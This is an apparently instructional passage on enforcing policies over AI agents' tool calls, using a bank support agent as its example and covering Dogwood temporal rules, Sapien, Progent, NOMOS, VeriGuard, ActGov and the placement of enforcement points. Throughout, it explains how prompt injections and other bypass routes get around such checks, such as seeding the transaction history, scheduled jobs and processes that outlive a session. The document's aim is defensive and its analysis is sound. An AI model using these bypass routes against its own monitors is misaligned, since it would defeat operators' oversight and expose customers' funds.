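A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what the program does. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own. They required such a monitor to ensure that everything the outside world observes obeys the rule, and to leave a run unchanged if it already obeys the rule.

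Suppose the bank requires an entry in a fraud-review register for every transfer, and the agent may make the entry after the transfer. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either let the transfer through and risk the entry never following, or halt a run that might have been about to comply. A monitor that can suppress actions can hold the transfer, tell the agent that it went through, and wait for the entry. It carries out both actions when the entry arrives, and doesn't make the transfer if the entry never arrives.

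Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for what they call infinite renewal properties. A run that goes on forever obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points where its actions so far obey the rule. At each of those points, the monitor can release the actions it has been holding. Every safety property qualifies, and so do some liveness properties, such as a rule that any program that takes an action must eventually perform an audit.

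The complaints rule still doesn't qualify. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a rule with the same structure, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If each new complaint arrives before the agent answers the previous one, the agent may answer every complaint, but at least one will always be open from the first complaint on. The monitor would never reach a point where it could release the backlog. The monitor also can't hold back the complaints, because they come from customers.

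The method also requires the monitor to pretend that an action has happened, which doesn't work for some actions. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't wait to see how a program handles the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Pretending is also risky with an AI agent, because if the monitor reports that a held transfer has gone through, the agent will probably tell the customer the same.

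Combining a deadline with the power to act does help with complaints. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), studied enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them, in real time. Such an enforcer could send a holding reply in the 47th hour. This would technically satisfy the bank's 48-hour rule, whether or not the reply helped the customer.

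### Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with rules that can refer to the history of an agent's tool calls. The rules do this through a clause called `when temporal`, which is Dogwood's main addition according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*. The history contains one event for each request and another for its outcome. The outcome is recorded as a response event if the call is permitted and completes, or as an error event if a rule denies it, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

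With Dogwood, the bank no longer needs its login system to issue a new token after verification. Its rule could look like this, in the style of AWS's own examples:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__initiate_transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Bank__verify_identity"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
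      input.account: context.input.account,
      output.verified: true
    }
};
```

Dogwood translates the temporal condition into an extra field in the request's context, alongside the arguments. When the agent proposes a transfer from account 4417, the Dogwood interpreter first searches the history for a successful verification of that account within the past hour and records in the field whether it found one. Cedar then evaluates the rule, treating the field like any other fact. Default deny and the priority of forbid rules therefore work as before, and every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule.

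InfoQ lists four operators for the common cases. The bank might use them as follows:

- `formerly` tests whether a matching event occurred within a period, as in the verification rule.
- `count_within` counts matching events. The bank could refuse a fourth verification attempt within an hour, to stop an impostor from guessing.
- `count_distinct_within` counts different values. The bank could refuse transfers to more than two destinations in a day.
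- `sum_within` adds up a value, which is what the $5,000 cap needs.

All four are shorthand for longer formulas in metric first-order temporal logic, a logic for statements about events and when they happen. Hublet and colleagues studied the same family of logic. AWS also documents `since within`, which tests whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event. The bank could use it to require that nobody has changed the customer's contact details since the verification.

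A rule that requires an earlier step offers less protection if the agent can easily fake that step. One AWS example rule permits transfers only to accounts the agent has looked up within the past hour. This would block a transfer to an account number the model invented. But if the lookup tool works for any account, an attacker who controls the agent can make it look up the attacker's account and then send the money. The verification rule is harder to get around because the agent can call `verify_identity` but can't choose the result.

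### Three transfers at once

InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which the choice between request and response events determines whether a cap works. An agent may propose several tool calls at once instead of waiting for each to finish. Suppose a customer's account has a cap of $5,000, no money has moved yet, and the agent proposes three transfers of $2,000 at once.

One version of the rule adds up the amounts in response events. When the service checks the first transfer, the total is zero, so it allows the transfer. The payment system takes a second or two to move the money, and the response event doesn't exist until it has finished. The service checks the second and third transfers before then, so the total is still zero both times. Even if the rule adds the proposed amount to the total, it compares only $2,000 with $5,000 each time.

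The other version adds up the amounts in request events. A request event exists as soon as the agent proposes the call, and AWS includes the current request in the total.

| Transfer | Total of responses | Verdict | Total of requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |
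| Money moved | $6,000 | | $4,000 | |

The two versions differ by one word and would behave the same in a test that sends one transfer after another. AWS's own example of a 12-hour cap uses requests.

The verification rule has to use the response rather than the request, because a request to verify someone doesn't show that the verification succeeded. If the agent proposes the verification and the transfer together, the service will deny the transfer even if the verification succeeds a moment later. The agent then has to try the transfer again, which is harmless. As a rule of thumb, use requests to enforce a limit and responses to grant a permission that depends on an earlier success.

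Counting requests can also make a cap too strict. If the payment system rejects a $2,000 transfer that the rule allowed, the request still counts toward the cap even though no money moved. A transfer that the rule denies would also count if its request stays in the total, so a customer who mistypes $500 as $50,000 could then send nothing for the next 12 hours. For a bank, a cap that is too strict is better than one that is too loose, but staff would need a way to correct the total.

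Request events also don't help if the service reads an outdated history. Kyvvu's engine keeps a shared record that can lag slightly behind events when many agents run at once. Kaptein and colleagues say this is sufficient for information barriers under normal conditions but may miss violations under heavy concurrency. Two transfers would get through in the same way if each check read the record before the other had updated it.

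### What the memory costs

To apply these rules, the service has to store events in order, and a check can take longer as the history grows. InfoQ notes that the history also needs durable storage, trustworthy timestamps and a limit on how long the operator keeps it, because tool calls contain sensitive data.

A larger drawback is that AWS's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions. For plain Cedar, the analysis can detect when one rule makes another useless, as in the shop where no gold customer could get a refund. It can't do this for a set of rules with temporal conditions, and AWS says it created a separate language for that reason instead of extending Cedar. The bank can recover part of the benefit by analysing its plain Cedar rules separately. If the analysis shows that a plain forbid rule covers any single transfer above $5,000, no temporal permit rule can let one through.

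AgentCore's memory is also limited. An operator can have 25 temporal rules per policy engine, with at most three temporal operators in each. No condition can look back further than 24 hours, so a weekly cap is impossible. More importantly, the history covers only one session, a series of calls that share an identifier. According to *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS article reprinted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, agents can't touch the stored history. But the calling program supplies the identifier, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count.

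If the bank's harness creates a session for each chat, a customer can send $5,000, close the chat, open another and send $5,000 more. The bank could derive the session identifier from the account number, so that all of a customer's chats about an account share one history. Even then, adding or changing a temporal rule ends the existing sessions and their replacements start empty, so a customer who had reached the cap could start again. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, AgentCore's rules can read the path P within a session but have no shared record Σ. If the cap must always hold, the bank should take the total from its payment system and supply it as a fact.

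Dogwood is also young. At its release, AWS described the open-source interpreter as suitable for testing the language but not for production. AWS has since announced a separate Dogwood Local Engine on the AWS Open Source Blog. Planned additions include calendar-based periods and liveness properties. Liveness properties would let the bank state that every complaint must be answered, but a gateway that only allows or denies calls still couldn't enforce that rule, because it can't produce an answer.

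### Sapien: a list of permitted sequences

The bank can write its rules in advance because it knows what its support agent is for. A personal assistant with access to someone's email, files and money has no fixed purpose. It should send money when the user asks it to refund whoever paid them last week, but not when the user asks for a summary of their inbox. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a service that writes new rules for each task.

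A language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and writes the rules before the agent starts. It doesn't read emails or web pages at this stage, so an attacker who plants text in them can't influence the rules. (If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, Sapien leaves a gap in the rules and fills it once the agent has fetched the page. In that case, whoever controls the page does control part of the rules.)

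The rules describe the sequences of tool calls that the task may need, and Sapien denies everything else. They use the notation of regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text, with operators for "first this, then that", "either this or that" and "any number of times". They can also store the result of one call and compare later calls with it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then pay only Acme, and only an amount on the list.

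Sapien compiles the rules into an automaton, like Schneider's monitor but with stored values attached to each state. Sometimes it has to track several possibilities at once. In one example from the paper, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each job starts with a search of the inbox. The agent first searches for "Bob". This search could belong to either job, so Sapien records both possibilities. After a second search, for "Acme", there are still two possible ways to match the searches to the jobs. The agent then proposes to forward message 9, an Acme invoice from the second search. This fits only the possibility that the second search belongs to the invoice job, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other possibility. When the agent replies to Bob, Sapien checks the reply against the first search.

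Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking. Toolathlon has 108 longer ones, with more than 600 tools. They used two of Google's Gemini models and two of Anthropic's Claude models. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all the Toolathlon tasks, and the other three ran 20 of them because of the cost. For comparison, the researchers had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

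The security test assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether the rules permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. It also assumed that any model that reads the attacker's text gives the answer the attacker wants. This test is demanding, but it makes sense for a guardrail because the result doesn't depend on how well the agent resists manipulation.

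| Attacks | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list does badly on Toolathlon because the researchers chose attacks that misuse the tools the task needs. If the task involves writing a file, the list permits writing any file. Sapien does better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from memory. The tool list ignores arguments as well as history, and only the model that wrote Sapien's rules had a chance to correct its draft. Rules that checked arguments but had no memory might have stopped a good share of the same attacks.

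Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without any rules. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded 43 times out of 80, compared with 45 without rules. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the rule-writing model hadn't seen. In one case, the rule required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database contained "London Luxury".

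How well agents recovered from a denial depended on the task. On the full Toolathlon set, they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls, but only 17 of those were followed by a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of the blocked calls would have made the change the user had asked for, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

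Users also have to wait longer. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien, including 148 seconds to write the rules, and 548 seconds without rules. On AgentDojo, average times rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model. Remembering earlier actions adds little to the delay, since checks that don't consult a model took less than a millisecond.

On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on meaning, usually the content of something the agent wrote. If the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, the rules can require the agent to read the feedback first and write to the right file, but they can't reliably stop it from turning a rejection into a recommendation to hire. Sapien can ask a language model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but the security test assumed that an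 attacker can fool that model too. Sapien also has no defence against planted text that makes the agent abandon the task, because an agent that stops working makes no call for Sapien to deny.

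## How does a written policy become rules a machine can check?

The bank's two transfer rules were easy to formalise because they already named an event, an amount and a period. Policy documents also contain vaguer sentences, such as "Refund reasonable charges promptly". Suppose the bank gives its agent a fifth tool, `refund_charge`, and wants this sentence to govern it. The tool takes an account, a charge number, the type of charge and an amount.

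A machine can check some of the conditions for a refund against the bank's records. The charge must exist on the verified customer's account, the refund can't be larger than the charge, and the charge must not have been refunded before. The sentence leaves these conditions out because an employee would take them for granted, but someone has to write them down for a machine.

Other parts need a decision from whoever owns the policy. "Charges" could mean only the bank's own fees, or it could also include card payments to shops. By "reasonable charges", the author presumably meant charges to which the customer has a reasonable objection, but the phrase literally means charges the bank was right to make.

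| Word | What a machine can check | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | The charge exists, and the total refunded does not exceed it | Whether the agent may refund part of a charge |
| "reasonable" | The amount, the charge's age, the number of earlier refunds | The limits, and who handles cases outside them |
| "charges" | The type of charge in the bank's ledger | Which types qualify |
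| "promptly" | The time since the customer asked | The deadline, and whom to alert when it passes |

Suppose the owner decides that the agent may refund overdraft and late-payment fees of up to $50, once a year per customer and within two working days, and that an employee handles everything else. A machine can check these rules, but they no longer match the original policy exactly. A customer who paid a $60 late fee because the bank's app was down has a better case than one who forgot a payment and incurred a $20 fee, yet the agent may refund only the $20 fee. Changing the limits would only change which cases are treated unfairly, so a person has to decide the doubtful ones. As with the deadline for complaints, a gateway can't ensure that the refund happens on time.

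### Writing the rules by hand

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language for agents in which each rule has three main parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, the check is a list of conditions, and the enforcement is the response if all the conditions hold. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
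enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

If the recipient isn't a family member, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, to run a predefined action, or to have the agent's own model reconsider. (For refunds, the bank would need an employee to confirm, since customers would happily approve their own.)

A compliance officer can read this rule without training. The difficult part is `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that somebody has to write. The function could check a list of verified relatives or merely compare surnames, and the rule would look the same.

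Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By the paper's counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, the code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The rules caught about 91% of the rest. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

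The researchers also tested a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the rule language can express known dangers, which is easier than identifying dangers in advance.

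In the same study, Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas the hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight. For the robot, they report 96% precision and 71% recall, so the rules missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. Some of the code rules fitted the examples in the prompt too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting system files might protect only the files named in the examples.

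A model can turn a vague requirement into a rule that is too strict. The robot's hand-written rule stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", the model produced a rule that banned pouring altogether. Wang and colleagues conclude that people should state requirements more precisely. The bank has the same problem with "reasonable". If nobody sets a limit, the model will set one, and the resulting rule will look as official as one the policy's owner had approved.

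### Progent: rules for a single request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the call's arguments. A rule can require an exact value, a range or a text pattern. Progent combines the rules into a verdict as Cedar does.

Progent also has a language model write rules for each user request, but unlike Sapien, it routinely revises them as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever is in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The first rules allow only a search for that email. The agent finds that the task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name.

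These revisions are risky because the model now reads text that an attacker may have written. One of the recent emails could contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose allowing that too. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, Progent adopts the new rules automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule.

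With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the revisions were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check after the initial rules.

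The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but it can't check whether they were too broad at the start. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B. Of 288 attacks, 16 succeeded, and 12 of those came from two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a certain file. Neither request contains the recipient's account number, so rules derived from it can't limit payments to that account, and the attacker's account number gets through. Shi and colleagues themselves list ambiguous requests and mistaken approvals as limitations.

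### NOMOS: from a policy document to a gate

A bank's policy determines whom the agent may pay, regardless of how the customer phrases the request. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, therefore derives its rules from the policy document, once for each version. It does this in four stages, and only the second uses a language model.

The first stage splits the document into clauses. In the second, the model turns each clause into candidate rules by choosing a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools it applies to. People prepare the list beforehand, and it has 34 conditions for the three customer-service domains in τ²-bench. The model can only complete the phrase "block when", because in an earlier version it wrote some rules backwards, so they blocked what the policy permitted. The model processes the document five times, and a candidate rule is kept only if it appears in a majority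 of those passes.

The third stage checks the candidate rules with ordinary software. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. The bank would have the same deadlock if `verify_identity` required a verified identity. NOMOS detects that the authentication tools are the only way to satisfy the condition and exempts them. It also removes rules that depend on an argument the tool doesn't have, and requirements that the user confirm lookups.

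The fourth stage writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from. The airline policy's 79 candidates became 10 rules, and the retail policy's 53 became 5. Most of the reduction comes from merging duplicates, but 29 airline and 7 retail candidates had structural defects. Yu and colleagues repeated the third stage on a separate sample of candidates with all the checks switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could never have worked.

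Some mistakes can't be found this way. A telecoms policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. To catch such errors, NOMOS replays the rules on recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% refusal rate at which NOMOS flags a rule for repair. The replay takes little compute, but it only finds rules that obstruct normal work, so it misses rules that are too lenient.

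### How well NOMOS's rules worked

For τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues measured how often the agent's changes to the database broke the policy. They checked the changes against separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because NOMOS would have scored perfectly against its own rules. Gemma 4 26B was both the agent and the model that extracted NOMOS's rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
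|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline figure of 66.3% depends on a strict reading in which the user must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%, still far above 2.6%. The differences in task completion could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly better at succeeding in all of two, three or four attempts at the same task, probably because a forbidden change often ruins the task.

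The extracted rules did at least as well as the alternatives. The airline agent completed 42.8% of tasks when the gate used the 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% when it used rules extracted by a more powerful model. On the retail tasks, 21 of the 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. The operator gets no warning when a rule is missing, because the agent carries on as if the clause didn't exist.

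AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. They changed the banking policy once, after seeing that it interfered with harmless tasks. These are the results for banking:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 36.5% | 77.1% |
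| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Having a model preselect the tools | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic rules | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The main banking rule allows payments only to recipients whom the customer has named or who already appear in the transaction history. It doesn't stop every payment that an attacker causes. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent followed the planted instruction but sent the money to someone the customer had paid before.

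The same idea interfered with ordinary work much more on Slack. Successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as an article that a colleague posted. A rule that accepts only targets the user has named can't distinguish such a request from an attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that these rules suit payments and bookings better than open-ended messaging, which seems right.

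### VeriGuard: proving that the code does what its contract says

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each rule as a Python function. A function is more flexible than a fixed list of conditions but harder to check, so the model also writes a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. For refunds, the contract might require that the function never approve more than $50.

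VeriGuard then refines both in three steps. It first looks for ambiguities and prompts the user to resolve them, so the bank could explain "reasonable". If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible answer. Next, VeriGuard generates tests and has the model revise the function until it passes them. Finally, the program Nagini tries to prove that the function fulfils its contract for every possible input. If the proof fails, VeriGuard returns the error to the model for another attempt.

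On Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero and raised the share of tasks completed from 42.1% to 63.3%. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of tasks.

The proof itself may have contributed little to these numbers. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, successful attacks reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for unusual inputs that neither the tests nor the benchmark contain. In two access-control tests, VeriGuard decided correctly every time for an agent that answers questions about hospital databases and 95–97% of the time for a web agent. AGrail, an earlier system that uses a model to check actions, reached 98% on the web tasks.

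### Rules that pass every check and are still wrong

A rule can be well formed, meaning that it refers to real tools and arguments and can take effect. A set of rules can also be proved to have a property, such as never allowing a refund above $50. Neither assurance guarantees that the rules match what the policy's owner meant. AgentCore is a good example because it provides both assurances automatically.

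An administrator describes in ordinary language which tools the agent may use and under what conditions, and a language model translates this into Cedar. AgentCore validates the draft against the schema, which catches invalid tools and arguments. Cedar Analysis then turns the rules into mathematical formulas and checks them for logical errors. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" *and* "Platinum". No customer can have both tiers, so the rule never permits a refund, and the author must have meant "or". Another rule permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is every order. AgentCore uses such findings to correct the draft.

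Suppose the bank describes its refund policy and gets this rule:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank__refund_charge",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"bank-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("verified_account") &&
  principal.getTag("verified_account") == context.input.account &&
  ["overdraft_fee", "late_fee"].contains(context.input.charge_type) &&
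  context.input.amount <= 50
};
```

The analysis finds nothing wrong, because the rule fits the schema and permits some refunds while refusing others. The bank can even use Cedar Analysis to prove that no refund above $50 will get through, by comparing the rule with one that permits all refunds up to $50. But the model left out the limit of one refund a year, so a customer could get five in one afternoon. The analysis can't detect this because a missing condition isn't a logical error, and the program has no record of what the owner intended.

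Comparing an old rule set with a new one can help the owner notice a mistake. AWS describes a shop that permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive, but someone at the shop still has to say whether that was intended.

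NOMOS made a mistake of this kind that passed both its structural checks and its replay. The airline's policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and NOMOS turned this into a ban on using the flight-update tool for such bookings. But cabin upgrades, which the policy allows even in basic economy, require the same tool. Yu and colleagues examined a sample of refusals, and all 15 under this rule were attempts to change only the cabin. The hand-written rules contained the same misreading, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The researchers found the error only after another language model reviewed the refusals against the full policy and they checked its objections against the records.

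Miculicich and colleagues likewise say that their proofs are only as sound as the user's check that the contract matches what the user intended. The bank could make that check by asking the policy's owner, before they see the rules, to decide 20 or 30 concrete refund cases, including a second refund in the same year and the $60 fee from the app failure. Staff can then run the same cases through the rules and look into every difference from the owner's decisions. Owners will probably find this easier than spotting a missing line in a rule, though it covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

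### Where the facts come from

The refund rule also depends on the `charge_type` that the agent supplies. If the agent labels a $45 restaurant payment as a "late_fee", by mistake or because of a prompt injection, the rule permits the refund even though its condition is written correctly. The bank should take only the charge number from the agent and look up the account, type and amount in its ledger.

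NOMOS applies this principle to all its facts, accepting them only from tool results and the user's own messages. As with Sankar and colleagues' service, the agent can't get a call approved by claiming the user has agreed.

However, attackers can sometimes influence what the tools return. The main banking rule counts anyone in the transaction history as a trusted recipient, so a thief could send the customer a few cents to appear in the history, then use a prompt injection to request a large payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their tests don't measure it because AgentDojo's attacks can alter text in existing records, not create new transactions. The bank could count only people the customer has previously paid as trusted recipients.

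Software can also misread a trustworthy source. In one test, a user's request to delete file 11 included a numbered list. NOMOS blocked the agent from deleting file 11, but allowed it when it tried to delete file 1 instead, because NOMOS counted the "1" in the list as the user naming file 1.

The user's messages are a good source for things the user is entitled to decide, such as whom to pay from their own account, but not for what the bank owes the user. Progent, like much of the research on prompt injection, is designed for an honest user and an attacker who plants text elsewhere. The assumption of an honest user may not hold for refunds, because the customer has an obvious reason to lie.

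*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes each proposed call with a fixed set of features. Software computes some of them directly, such as whether the agent is still waiting for an approval. Others require understanding text, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page, and for these a language model chooses from a short list of answers. Fixed rules then use the features to decide whether to allow the call.

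A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. Before anyone uses them, a solver searches all possible combinations of features for one that would violate a stated security requirement. An administrator also reviews the rules.

This approach could bring back some of the meaning of "reasonable". A model could classify the customer's complaint as "bank error", "customer error" or "unclear", and a rule could allow refunds only for bank errors. Nothing the customer wrote could make the model grant a new permission, but a convincing story might still get the wrong classification, and with it a refund. The solver's proof covers what the rules do with each classification, not whether the model chose the right one.

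Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

| | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, ActGov | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 3.1–6.9% | 0% | 3.6–11.1% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 65–88% | 61–76% | 47–77% | 43–67% |

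With Progent, the same models completed only 3–22% of the AgentDyn tasks. But ActGov had an advantage, because its rules had gone through ten rounds of revision, with human review, on the other half of each benchmark's attacks. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 10%. When they used the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it fell from 76% to 22%. No attacks succeeded in either case, since the rules blocked most actions they hadn't been designed for. A bank that adopted another company's rules, or gave its agent several new tools, could expect the rules to block legitimate tasks in the same way until it revised them.

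VeriGuard relies more heavily on a model. Its verified function needs arguments such as a list of recipients, which a language model extracts from the agent's prompt, its output and any other available context. The instructions for generating rules include an example of this step in which an email is to go to alex@example.com and to Dona. The text doesn't give Dona's address, but the expected result lists dona@example.com.

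If a company allowed emails only to addresses ending in example.com, a function proven to enforce that rule correctly would approve this email, even though Dona's real address might be a private account elsewhere. The email tool would then send the message to whatever address the agent had put in the call.

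## Where should the check sit, and which actions never reach it?

Even a correct rule with accurate facts has no effect on an action that never reaches the enforcement service. Anderson required the system to always invoke its reference monitor, and whether a modern service meets that requirement depends largely on where its enforcement point is placed. The placement also determines how much the service can learn about each action, and the position that catches the most actions provides the least information about them.

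### Four positions

Suppose the bank's agent calls `initiate_transfer` to move $1,800, and the tool runs on a separate server that the harness contacts over HTTP. The bank could check the transfer in four places.

- A gateway receives the request on its way to the tool server. It can read the tool's name, the account, the destination and the amount, but not the conversation, unless the harness sends that too. Actions that don't pass through the gateway leave no trace there.
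- The harness's own permission system makes its decision before the harness sends the call. It can use the tool's name, the arguments and the session so far, including what the customer wrote. It also covers tools that run inside the harness. Once a tool has started, though, the permission system doesn't follow what the tool's code does.
- A policy library is code that a developer adds to the agent's program. It runs at about the same moment as the permission system, but the bank can write its rules in a proper rule language.
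- The operating-system kernel is the part of the system through which every program opens files, starts other programs and connects to networks. On Linux, a technology called eBPF lets an administrator attach small checking programs to these operations. For the transfer, such a program could find out which process opened a connection and to what address. It could not find out the tool's name or the amount, so it could not apply the $5,000 cap.

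A check in the kernel makes up for this by covering more actions. If a script writes a file without making a tool call, the write bypasses the gateway but still goes through the kernel. However, the kernel also handles every unrelated program on the machine, which adds irrelevant events. The bank would also have to install the check on the same machine as the agent, which is harder than putting a gateway in front of its tools.

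### 15 routes and eight designs

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out which actions each position can check. They began with a list of 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, based on how real harnesses carry out actions. (Two AI models proposed routes as well, and the researchers and the models reviewed each other's lists.)

Four of the routes are calls to a tool server: over HTTP, through a direct pipe to a local program, over some other local connection, or from inside another tool. The other 11 include tools that work entirely in the harness's memory, programs the harness launches, direct network connections and delegation to another agent.

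The researchers then defined eight designs, from no control at all to a check in the kernel, and derived what happens on each route. An action is "checked" if its route crosses an enforcement point. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter, and "bypassed" if it meets neither. On some routes the result depends on how the operator has set up the system. Counting the routes for each design gives these totals:

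| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
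| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These totals come from analysing the designs, not from testing products. Only tools whose effects stay in the harness's memory bypass the kernel, because they make no requests to it. Harness permissions do cover those tools, so the two positions complement each other.

Five kinds of action never reach a check unless it sits in the kernel: operations that a tool's code performs directly on the machine, requests that go through another local program, jobs handed to a scheduler, processes that keep running after their tool call has ended, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Even a kernel check covers scheduled jobs only if someone has attached it to the right operation.

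Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel gives the operator more information about each action but no extra coverage. That holds for those five routes but is too strong as a general claim. In their analysis, a gateway alone may check calls made from inside another tool, depending on the set-up, yet they count the same route as bypassed when harness permissions are added. Adding a second control shouldn't switch off the first, so the combined design probably deserves a slightly better score. A network filter would also keep working alongside harness permissions.

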